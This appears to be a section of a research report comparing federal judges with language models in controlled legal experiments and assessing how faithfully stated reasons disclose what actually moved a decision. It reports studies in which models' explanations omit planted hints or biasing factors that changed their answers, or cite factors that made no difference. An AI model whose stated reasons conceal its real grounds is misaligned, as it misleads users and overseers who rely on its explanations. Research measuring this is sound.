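War crimes appeals are unlike most judges' daily work, so for *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges an ordinary car accident case and 50 minutes to decide it. They registered their plan in advance.

A passenger suffered severe injuries while a friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. Three features varied at random:

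- The court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a fixed rule, under which the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard that looks for the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time.
- The accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
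- Either the passenger or the driver was the more sympathetic person. The details included work as a paramedic or a drug dealer, for example.

*Silicon Formalism*, in which Posner and Saran repeat this experiment, gives the judges' decisions in each group.

| Judges who applied the cap | Law requires the cap | Law requires full compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | 3 of 5 | 1 of 8 |
| South Dakota (standard) | 6 of 23 | 9 of 25 |
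| All | 9 of 28 (32%) | 10 of 33 (30%) |

Only 32 of the 61 judges, or 52 percent, reached the result that the law was supposed to require. Judges applied the cap about equally often whether the law required it or not. Under the Wyoming rule, 10 of 13 judges followed the law, compared with 22 of 48 under the South Dakota standard, but 13 judges are too few for a firm comparison. The 2021 working-paper version of *Law Matters* reported "stronger evidence" that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but the published abstract describes the evidence as "at best weak".

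GPT-5 reached the expected result in all 200 runs, 25 for each of the eight versions. It did so again when the prompt announced the experiment, which is one of the remedies Gui and Toubia recommend. It failed to identify the study from its materials and several times attributed them to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. This makes it less likely that GPT-5 was simply recalling the published answers.

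| | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Similar percentages in this table can come from different behaviour. GPT-4.1's figure is exactly 50 percent because it always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule. It apparently chose the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the court's own law required. The judges' 52 percent came from individual judges who disagreed about the same files.

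The difference between 52 and 100 percent also depends on what counts as following the law. *Silicon Formalism* itself expresses doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one answer, since the standard requires courts to weigh several connections between the states and the case. If either answer was defensible there, only the 13 judges in Wyoming can be assessed on whether they followed the law. Three of them departed from the rule, so the contrast with GPT-5 is much smaller.

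### Two findings of no sympathy effect

Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that the judges favoured the more sympathetic person, and no model in the table, including GPT-5, showed a significant effect. The evidence behind these two null results is very different.

The regression in *Silicon Formalism* estimates that, among the judges, a sympathetic driver raised the chance of a cap by 21 percentage points, with an interval from −9 to 52. The estimate is large but not statistically significant. The 35-point effect from the war crimes appeal is well within the interval, so an effect of that size could have gone undetected.

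The 21-point estimate is also fragile. In the raw counts, 10 of 30 judges applied the cap when the driver was sympathetic and 9 of 31 when the passenger was, a difference of only 4 points. The regression estimate is much larger because it weights all eight versions of the case equally, although one version went to only two judges. Both of those judges applied the cap, and if one had not, the estimate would have been about 9 points.

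Even the simple comparison has a wide margin of error, from roughly −19 to 28 points. The effects in the two experiments, 37 points and 4 points, differ by 33 points, with a standard error of about 18. These estimates are too imprecise to show that sympathy sways judges in war crimes appeals but not in car accident cases.

GPT-5 applied the cap in exactly half of its 100 runs with a sympathetic driver and half of its 100 runs with a sympathetic passenger, and every decision matched the expected answer. If it tended to depart from that answer more than 3 percent of the time in either group, at least one departure would very probably have appeared. Any effect of sympathy on its decisions in these files must therefore be small.

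That precision applies only to GPT-5 and these eight files. The model treated every version as a clear case, so sympathy might still matter in a dispute where GPT-5 was undecided. The judges' decisions, by contrast, were so divided that sympathy could have had a large effect, but there were too few judges to measure it.

### Aversion to the damage cap

The judges did lean toward full compensation. The law required 46 percent of them to apply the cap, but only 31 percent did. The 2021 working paper calls the number who chose full compensation unexpected. *Silicon Formalism* develops an explanation Klerman and Spamann had also considered, that judges thought it unjust to limit a badly injured woman's compensation. In support, it notes that fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps.

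This is a plausible unstated ground, but the experiment was not designed to test it. In every version Kansas had a cap and Nebraska did not, so the cap never varied separately from the choice of state. The experiment did randomise the place of the accident. In the regression, moving the accident from Kansas to Nebraska made judges 32 percentage points less likely to apply Kansas law, with an interval from 2 to 62 points. The simple difference was 17 points, 40 percent against 23. Random assignment supports the claim that the location made a difference, but it does not explain why. The reason is harder to identify because the two people's home state changed whenever the location did.

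Several other motives would produce the same decisions. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a summary by Klerman and Spamann posted by Lutzi (2023), describes the judges as having "some pro-plaintiff bias". A judge who wants injured people to win, whatever the law on caps, would choose Nebraska as often as one who objects to caps. The summary also says that judges in South Dakota tended to apply the law of the place of the accident, but only 26 of 48 did so in the published counts.

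In South Dakota, 17 judges chose full compensation when they were expected to apply the cap, and none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. Nine of the 17 made the legal mistake of treating the two people as living in different states, because they looked at where each lived at the time of the trial instead of the accident. Five of the nine judges who wrongly applied the cap made the same mistake, so it was not simply a pretext for avoiding the cap. But the mistake led 9 of 23 judges to full compensation and only 5 of 25 to the cap. Perhaps judges checked their reasoning less carefully when they liked the result, but the numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance.

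In Wyoming, where the rule leaves less room for argument, two judges refused to apply a cap that the law required. Both openly mentioned the cap and relied on a public policy exception. Judges may state such a ground when they need it to escape a rule and omit it when a flexible standard makes it unnecessary, though two judges are too few to establish that. One judge in South Dakota mentioned the size of the award as "a possible thought on the sympathy scale (I know, I know)" but still chose the cap.

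GPT-4o shows the same tendency more clearly. All 21 of its departures from the expected answer came in South Dakota and favoured full compensation. Seven of the 21 explanations mentioned that Nebraska had no cap. Twelve contained the mistake about where people lived, a rate similar to the judges'.

A researcher could test for aversion to caps directly by giving the cap to Nebraska instead, or by removing it from both states and seeing whether the preference for Nebraska disappeared. This would take a few edits and some more runs with a model, whereas testing judges would mean recruiting another group willing to spend an hour on the experiment.

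### One version per judge and no real parties

Each judge decided only one version of one case, so neither experiment can show which judges a factor influenced. In the war crimes appeal, 14 judges upheld Vuković's conviction. The 37-point difference suggests that five or six of them would have acquitted Horvat, but nobody can tell which ones. Sympathy did not affect the others' decisions, so they were accurate in not mentioning it. If we ignore sampling error, Fischman's bounds imply that swapping the defendants would have changed the decisions of between 37 and 50 percent of judges like these.

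Sampling error is large with so few judges. An effect would have to be about 33 percentage points for an experiment with 61 judges to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Only very large estimates can reach statistical significance in such a sample, so the ones that do are likely to be too large. An experiment of this kind would need roughly 6,800 judges to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 3.4 points, the average size of the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found in models. Judges could share such a bias with the models, and no experiment so far would show it.

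The judges' decisions had no consequences for anyone outside the experiment. They worked without a hearing, clerks or colleagues, gave a short anonymous explanation, and no one could appeal. A judge who has to publish an opinion and send a real person to prison might resist an irrelevant influence better, or might only take more care over the reasons. Spamann and colleagues defend the realism of the war crimes case by pointing out that single judges decide many ordinary cases on paper in about an hour. They also report that the participants concentrated hard, and that four actual or potential participants had reservations about deciding such a grave matter so quickly. This is good evidence that the judges took the task seriously, but not that they would decide a real appeal the same way.

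Court records can provide a partial check on these experiments. Klerman's *Bias in Choice of Law* combines the car accident experiment with a database of real vehicle accident cases, and finds some evidence that both federal and state courts favour plaintiffs when they choose which state's law to apply. All the judges in the experiment were federal, so the evidence about state courts must come from the records. The real cases were not randomly varied, and the mock case had no real plaintiff. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, a bias that appears in both is less likely to be a product of either one's flaws.

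## Measuring whether an influential factor was disclosed in the reasons

The disclosure rate, one of the two components of the distance between stated and actual grounds, is a conditional probability:

disclosure rate = P(reasons cite the factor | the factor moved the decision)

To measure how often reasons disclose an influential factor, a researcher has to know which decisions the factor changed and then check whether the reasons for those decisions cite it. Rerunning cases through a language model identifies the model's changed decisions, at least approximately, but there is no equivalent list for individual judges.

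### Which decisions the factor moved

With a language model, the researcher takes the pairs of cases in which changing a factor changed the decision, and counts how often the model's reasons cite that factor. Arcuschin and colleagues did this for religion in loan decisions.

Some of those decisions would have changed anyway, though. In the invented rerun of 1,000 bail files, 100 decisions changed when the researcher changed the defendant's clothes, but about 80 might have changed if the researcher had resubmitted the same files. If the reasons cite clothes in 15 of the 100 pairs, the disclosure rate appears to be 15 percent. But if 80 of the changes were random and all 15 citations belong to the other 20, the rate among decisions changed by the clothes is 75 percent.

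Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, criticise tests of model explanations for neglecting this problem. They want researchers to measure random variation and sensitivity to wording separately. They also note that asking a model for an explanation can change its answers, so a model may decide cases differently when it is asked for reasons. Submitting each file repeatedly helps here too, because the researcher can then count only the files where the probability of release clearly differs.

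Experiments on judges set limits on the disclosure rate, though they do not show which judges a factor influenced. Suppose 100 judges decide the appeal of an unsympathetic defendant and 60 uphold the conviction, while another 100 decide the appeal of a sympathetic defendant and 40 uphold it. If no judge is harsher on the sympathetic defendant, about 20 of the 60 would have overturned the conviction had the defendant been sympathetic. The limits on the share of those 20 who disclosed the influence depend on how many of the 60 opinions cite the defendant's character.

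| Opinions citing character, out of 60 | Disclosure rate among the 20 judges it moved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 15 | 0 to 75% |
| 40 | 0 to 100% |
| 55 | 75 to 100% |
| 60 | 100% |

The reasoning is the same as for Fischman's limits on disagreement. If *k* of *n* opinions cite the factor and it moved *m* of the judges, the number of moved judges who cite it is at least *k* + *m* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *k* and *m*. If some judges do react in the opposite direction, character may have moved more than 20 of the 60 judges, but the limits in the table still hold.

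Not knowing which judges a factor influenced makes a great deal of difference to the measured disclosure rate if some opinions mention the factor, but none if no opinion does. No judge in the war crimes appeal mentioned sympathy, so the disclosure rate was zero whichever judges it influenced. However, the sample was small, since the choice of defendant probably changed only about eleven of the 31 decisions. Even if judges in general disclosed such an influence nearly a quarter of the time, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of the eleven mentioned it.

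*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) also found no disclosure, in models that graded texts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were shown pairs of answers to a question, or pairs of short stories, and asked which was better. Labels gave each text an invented date or author. GPT-4o preferred the first answer 72 percent of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and 42 percent when the dates were reversed. No justification in any condition mentioned a label, so the disclosure rate is zero regardless of how many verdicts the labels changed. The prompt may have contributed to this result, since it asked for a brief explanation of why the chosen text was better, and a text's date is not an obvious reason to give.

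### Planted hints

Most research on disclosure by models uses planted hints. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. A switch to the hinted answer is less likely to be random than a change of answer in general.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes how the method developed. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023 by planting patterns in the example questions or attributing an answer to an authority. They found that these features influenced models' answers even when the models' reasoning did not mention them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length, using six types of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1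 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so longer reasoning does not indicate fuller disclosure.

Young applied the same hints to 12 models with publicly available weights and 498 questions in early 2026. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. The disclosure rate for one factor therefore does not reliably predict the rate for another.

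The result also depends on which text the researcher reads. Many models write a long chain of thought and then a shorter answer for the user. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only about 28.6 percent of the answers. He suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. A more ordinary explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the chain of thought. A judicial opinion is more like the answer, because it is written for others to read. Comparing opinions with chains of thought would therefore make models look more candid than comparing opinions with answers would.

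### Mentioning a factor and relying on it

Deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint is itself a matter of judgment. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 answers that hints had changed:

- A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgement in 74.4 percent.
- The same search, followed by a vote of three language models on the cases it missed, found 82.6 percent.
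- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a *reason* for the answer, found 69.7 percent.

The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve under the combined search and vote (98.9 percent) but seventh under Claude's stricter test (68.3 percent). OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

| Type of hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged (search and vote) | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) |
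|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's suggestion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Information about the grading | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Improperly obtained information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The disagreement is greatest for other people's suggestions. In 883 of those cases the search and vote found an acknowledgement and Claude did not, while the opposite happened only twice. Young gives a typical example: a model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. The text mentions the hint but presents the answer as independently reached, even though the model had given a different answer without the hint.

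By Claude's test, models acknowledged improperly obtained information more than twice as often as they acknowledged their own supposed earlier answers. But the improperly obtained information changed about five times as many answers, so it still changed more answers without being acknowledged, 667 compared with 419.

Young regards both readings as defensible, and he had no human labels to compare them with. For judicial opinions, the stricter reading is closer to how lawyers read, since they learn to separate the grounds for a decision (*ratio decidendi*) from remarks made in passing (*obiter dicta*). In an opinion, the judge recounts the facts and the parties' arguments before deciding anything, so a keyword search would find "remorse" in many opinions where it had no part in the reasoning. This report's definition of an unstated ground also follows the stricter reading, since it covers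 a factor that the judge mentions only to dismiss.

A bare mention can still be useful, because it shows an appeal lawyer that the judge noticed the factor and suggests what to test in a rerun of a model. Someone looking for signs of prejudice might reasonably note a mention that a lawyer looking for the legal basis would skip. But a single comparison should not mix the two readings. Spamann and Klöhn's figure of 61 percent, for example, measures how often the precedent appeared in the judges' reasons, so it would be misleading next to a rate from Claude's test. When the reasons don't mention a factor at all, as happened with sympathy, both readings give zero.

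### Effects and mentions across all the factors in a case

Planted hints test one factor at a time, and usually one that would never occur in a real case. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, looked at all the factors a question already contained. For each factor they had GPT-4o write altered versions of the question, with the factor changed or removed, and then collected 50 responses to every version. They calculated two numbers:

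effect = average of D(answers to the altered question ‖ answers to the original)

mention = share of explanations implying that the factor influenced the answer

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are the same. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between effect and mention across its factors. Because the effect is a change in probabilities, it can reflect an influence too weak to change the most likely answer.

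In one question, a rich man and a low-income man both volunteer for a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven. The model has to choose which man is "generally incompetent" or answer that this cannot be determined.

| Factor | Effect on GPT-3.5 | Mentioned by GPT-3.5 | Effect on GPT-4o | Mentioned by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
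| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy they were | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o always cited the factor that hardly affected its answers, never cited the one that mattered, and scored −0.34. Both models nearly always said that the answer could not be determined, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the text no longer mentioned wealth, both often picked the man who asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues attribute the original refusal to safety training that discourages judgments about social groups. The refusal may well have been sensible, but the stated reason for it was incomplete.

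GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had a large effect. A correlation can be high while disclosure is low because it depends on how often the explanations mention each factor relative to the others. For example, if three factors had effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the explanations mentioned them 1, 2 and 3 percent of the time, the correlation would be perfect. The score therefore cannot be converted into a disclosure rate. Unlike the disclosure rate, though, it falls when explanations cite factors that made no difference.

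On 30 questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the models scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The uncertainty is large because there were so few questions. On the social questions, the 90 percent intervals run from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o, so the evidence for ranking GPT-3.5, the older model, first is weak.

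### Explanations as a guide to the next case

Lawyers read a judge's opinions partly to predict how the judge will rule in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether the explanations of language models are useful in that way. A second model, the predictor, saw a question and the first model's answer, and had to guess how the first model would answer a similar question that differed in one or two features. It guessed once without the first model's explanation and once with it. With A₀ and A₁ for its accuracy without and with the explanation,

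gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the gain is 30 percent. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

Most of this gain does not require inside knowledge. When the predictor read an explanation by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain was about nine-tenths as large. For the Claude models, it was 28.0 percent with another model's explanation and 30.2 percent with their own. The advantage of a model's own explanation was small, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, but clearly above zero in every family. This is some evidence against Herrewijnen and colleagues' view that models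 have no access to the processes behind their answers. Part of the advantage may come from the model drawing on its own chain of thought, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which does not write one.

Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures, but when the men and women changed places, it made the car swerve and kill the men.

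An average gain can easily miss an influence like this one. If race changes 3 percent of a model's decisions, a predictor given an explanation that never mentions race can still be right about nearly all of the decisions. The biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found are about this size, so a high gain would not rule them out.

Mayne and colleagues prefer their measure partly because they expect planted hints to become less informative. As models improve, hints mislead fewer of them, and a disclosure rate based on a few unusual failures is weak evidence about ordinary decisions. Tests that use relevant features avoid this problem, since a good model *should* change its answer when the patient's symptoms change.

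### Stated grounds that made no difference

A judge who cited every fact in the file would have a disclosure rate of 100 percent, but readers could not tell from the opinion which facts mattered. To detect this, a researcher has to estimate the reverse probability, P(the factor affected the decision | the reasons cite it). In the war crimes appeal, most judges cited a precedent that had no detectable effect on their decisions.

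In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) looked for the same failure in seven open-weight models. They told each model to name the legal authority it relied on, and the models named the right one in 67 to 100 percent of responses. They then swapped the authority for another, kept the facts of the case the same, and checked whether the verdict changed. Each model decided 30 cases for each comparison.

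| Material | What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | Article of the human rights convention | 31 to 66% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | Subject area, such as criminal procedure | 30 to 77% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Contract clause | 43 to 50% |
| US cases that cite a precedent | Name of the precedent, replaced by "Doe v. Roe" | 0 to 22% |

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it. The naming rate alone is weak evidence of anything, because the models were following an instruction. The swap rates need more interpretation.

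In the first three rows, the swap changes the question as well as the authority. A model might be asked first whether prison staff violated a man's right to private life (Article 8), and then whether the same facts amounted to torture or inhuman treatment (Article 3). The correct answer to both could be no. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also selected cases in which the correct answers differ, so that a model that always applied the right article correctly would change its verdict every time. In the human rights cases, five models changed their verdicts only 21 to 53 percent of the time.

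Ordinary mistakes account for part of the shortfall. Qwen3-8B was right in 89 percent of the cases it answered about Article 8. If it were as accurate about Article 3 and its errors were independent, it would change its verdict in about 80 percent of the selected cases (0.89² + 0.11²). It changed its verdict in 48 percent. Chance and ordinary mistakes can't easily explain a gap that large, although the model may be much worse at judging Article 3.

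For comparison, Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning, and 14 to 23 percent of verdicts changed. Swapping one of these two articles for the other changed 31 to 59 percent, so the authority seems to matter beyond the effect of wording. But an invented authority changed 10 to 52 percent, and for two of the five models it changed more verdicts than the real swap did. Those models may have been reacting more to an unfamiliar prompt than to the law.

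In the last row, the question does not change, since the model chooses among the same five descriptions of a holding in both versions. But the edit removes only the precedent's name, and the surrounding text may be enough to identify the right holding. A judge would probably also choose the same holding with the name blacked out. The low rates in that row are therefore not good evidence that the models ignored the precedent.

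With 30 cases, none of these rates is precise. The 95 percent interval for one model's swap rate in the human rights cases runs from 14 to 48 percent. For the model that never changed its choice when the precedent's name was removed, the published interval is zero to zero, because resampling data that contain no changes cannot produce a change. That result comes from 18 usable cases and would be compatible with a true rate of 15 percent.

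### Reported and estimated weights

The measures described so far were designed for models or depend on rerunning cases, which makes them hard to apply to people. Psychologists have a method that works for both people and models. The decision-maker chooses between many pairs of options, and the researcher estimates from these choices how much weight each feature received. The decision-maker then reports the weights, and the researcher correlates the reports with the estimates.

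Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, used this method with Americans who made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine features, such as size and kitchen quality for homes, or plot and cinematography for films. The correlation, calculated separately for each person, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had used a single feature, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

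People might infer their weights from the choices they remember making, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person to work out the weights. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the participants seem to have had some knowledge that their choices did not reveal. Decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of only 0.44 for the home studies.

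Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary characters. Each character made one type of decision, such as choosing a condo or a refrigerator, according to five randomly chosen weights. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. When the models later reported the weights, without seeing any of their own choices, their reports correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned the random preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the result.

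Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For preferences the models already had, they rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Common sense could explain more of the accuracy for those existing preferences, because a model that prefers what most people prefer can report its weights correctly by describing most people.

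Plunkett and colleagues describe the trained models as about as accurate as the people in the earlier experiments, citing the figure of 0.80, but the numbers are calculated differently. Morris and colleagues averaged the correlations found within each person, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled the weights for all 100 types of decision into one correlation. If one decision-maker reports every weight exactly and another reports exactly half of every weight, each has a correlation of 1, but pooling their reports gives about 0.95 if their weights are similarly spread. Pooling can therefore lower the models' figures relative to the human ones. On the other hand, the people had no training in reporting weights, so the fairer comparison is with the models before that training. Recalculating the models' correlations separately for each type of decision would remove the difference in calculation,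 but each correlation would be very noisy because it would use only five weights.

Both experiments measure what a decision-maker *can* report when asked about each feature in a list. A judicial opinion or a chain of thought contains what the writer chose to mention, which may be much less. Morris and colleagues also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, and people choosing a film have little reason to hide that they like good dialogue. Judges may do worse with factors they would not expect to matter, such as the order of cases, which nearly all the Israeli parole board members dismissed when Danziger and colleagues asked about it.

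## Effect sizes and base rates: what the numbers mean and how they convert

Researchers report a factor's influence in percentage points, percentages of a starting rate, odds ratios or standardised scores. The same effect can look large in one unit and small in another, and some conversions need a base rate that the publication may not give.

### The common units

Write p₀ for the rate of an outcome without the factor and p₁ for the rate with it.

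- The *percentage-point difference* is p₁ − p₀.
- The *relative change* is (p₁ − p₀) / p₀. A rise from 30 to 55 percent is 25 points, or a relative increase of 83 percent.
- The *odds* of an outcome are p / (1 − p), so a 75 percent chance means odds of 3. The *odds ratio* is the odds with the factor divided by the odds without it.
- *Cohen's h* is 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₀). This formula stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent.
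- *Cohen's d* applies to amounts, such as months in prison. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual outcomes vary.

By convention, an h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Three changes of 25 percentage points show how much the apparent size of an effect can depend on the unit.

| Change in the rate | Points | Relative change | Odds ratio | Cohen's h |
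|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 30% | 25 | +500% | 8.1 | 0.71 |
| 30% to 55% | 25 | +83% | 2.9 | 0.51 |
| 75% to 100% | 25 | +33% | infinite | 1.05 |

The last row has the smallest relative change but the largest odds ratio and h. Relative change also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. If a court's grant rate rises from 75 to 100 percent, grants increase by a third, but refusals fall by 100 percent.

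Cohen's d causes a different problem when judges are compared with a model. Suppose a factor adds three months to judges' average sentence and one month to a model's. If the standard deviation of sentences for the same file is 20 months across judges and 2 months across runs of the model, d is 0.15 for the judges and 0.5 for the model. The model's d is larger even though its bias is smaller, because its sentences vary less.

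Researchers sometimes convert odds ratios to d with the formula d ≈ ln(odds ratio) × √3/π, which turns an odds ratio of 2.9 into about 0.59. The conversion assumes that each yes-or-no decision comes from a hidden continuous score with a logistic (bell-shaped) distribution. It gives no finite value when a rate is 0 or 100 percent.

### Large effect sizes from single decisions

Many of the rates in the comparisons of language models with federal judges are at or near 100 percent. *Silicon Formalism* compares GPT-5 with the judges on each of the eight versions of the case in the car accident experiment. Posner and Saran do the same for GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal.

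| Comparison with the judges | Judges | Model | Points | Cohen's h (absolute) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, a version set in South Dakota | 75% | 100% | 25 | 1.05 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5, a version set in Wyoming | 75% | 100% | 25 | 1.05 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o, precedent supports acquittal | 86% | 76% | 10 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o, unsympathetic defendant and precedent for conviction | 100% | 96% | 4 | 0.40 | above 0.99 |

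The first two rows have the same "large" h, but the published counts imply that twelve judges decided the South Dakota version and only four the Wyoming one, so a single judge accounts for the entire difference there. h also depends heavily on GPT-5's perfect record. If GPT-5 had erred in one of its 25 runs on either version, the difference would have dropped only from 25 to 21 points, but h from 1.05 to 0.64.

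By Cohen's h, the 4-point difference in the last row is larger than the 10-point difference above it. Posner and Saran say this highlights "a meaningful difference" between GPT-4o and the judges, but the 4-point difference comes from one run out of 25. They defend h by arguing that a group that never does something differs in kind from one that sometimes does. That is reasonable when there is good evidence that the rate really is zero, but seven judges and 25 runs are too few to provide it.

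Odds ratios can exaggerate an effect in a similar way. In Posner and Saran's regressions, replacing a judge with GPT-4o multiplies the odds of upholding the conviction by 78 in one regression and by 36 in another. When the defendant is sympathetic and the precedent supports conviction, the judges' estimated rate of upholding the conviction is about 47 percent in the first regression. Multiplying the odds by 78 raises this to 99 percent, and multiplying them by 36 raises it to 97 percent. The probability roughly doubles in both cases, even though one odds ratio is more than twice the other.

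Posner and Saran also write that GPT-4o was "roughly 18 times less likely" to uphold the conviction when the precedent supported acquittal. Its rate of upholding fell from 98 to 76 percent. The odds fell by a factor of roughly that size, but the probability fell by less than a quarter.

Percentage points are easier to read, but they still depend on how the researcher averages the cases. GPT-5 followed the law 48 points more often than the judges if every judge counts equally. The difference is 39 points in the *Silicon Formalism* regression, which gives equal weight to each version of the case. Readers also have to check how the variables are coded, because a coefficient of −0.32 for the court's location means a difference of 32 points, while the coefficient of 0.78 for GPT-5 in the same column means 39.

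### Recovering a base rate

A relative change cannot be converted into points without the rate it started from. The abstract of Heyes and Saberian's *Temperature and Decisions* (2019) gives the effect of a 10°F rise only as a 6.55 percent reduction in favourable decisions, which a reader could easily mistake for 6.55 percentage points. Spamann gives both figures, so the base rate follows by division:

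1.1 points / 0.0655 = 16.8 percent

The figure is 16.4 percent with the unrounded estimate of 1.075 points, which Roodman quotes. That estimate did not hold up after later corrections, but the arithmetic is still a useful example.

Judges granted asylum more often than that base rate suggests, because the original data counted withdrawn and abandoned claims as refusals. In Spamann's rebuilt data for the same years, judges granted or refused asylum in only 52 percent of completed cases. If 16.4 percent of all completed cases ended in a grant, judges granted asylum in about 32 percent of the cases they decided.

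If the weather affected only the judges' decisions, an effect of 1.1 points across all completed cases would be about 2.1 points among the decided ones. The relative change would be 6.55 percent either way, because adding cases that can only count as refusals shrinks the difference in points but doesn't affect the relative change in grants.

*Temperature and convictions*, a study of Indian courts, gives all three numbers: convictions rose by 1.1 percentage points on days with a maximum above 37.7°C, a 6.2 percent increase on a base of about 18 percent. These figures look almost identical to the original asylum estimate, but that estimate is for each additional 10°F at any temperature. Converting the outcomes to the same unit therefore does not make the two effects comparable.

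### Odds ratios change when cases are pooled

Odds ratios from reruns and from court records can differ even if the judge and the model behave identically and nothing confounds the records. Suppose bail cases fall into two equally large groups, one weaker and one stronger. A pressed suit raises the chance of release from 10 to 50 percent in the weaker group and from 50 to 90 percent in the stronger group.

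| | Weaker cases | Stronger cases | All cases together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released without the suit | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Released with the suit | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Difference in points | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Relative change | +400% | +80% | +133% |
| Odds ratio | 9 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Cohen's h | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The suit multiplies the odds by 9 in every case, but the pooled odds ratio is 5.4. The pooled ratio is lower because pooling averages the rates, which moves them away from 0 and 100 percent, and a 40-point difference corresponds to a smaller odds ratio in the middle of the scale than near the ends.

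A researcher reruns 200 such files, 100 from each group, with and without the suit, and compares the two decisions for each file. On average, adding the suit changes detention to release in 90 files and release to detention in 10, which gives an odds ratio of 90/10, or 9. If a court heard the same mix of cases and defendants wore suits at random, the release rates in its records would be 70 percent with a suit and 30 percent without, which gives an odds ratio of 5.4.

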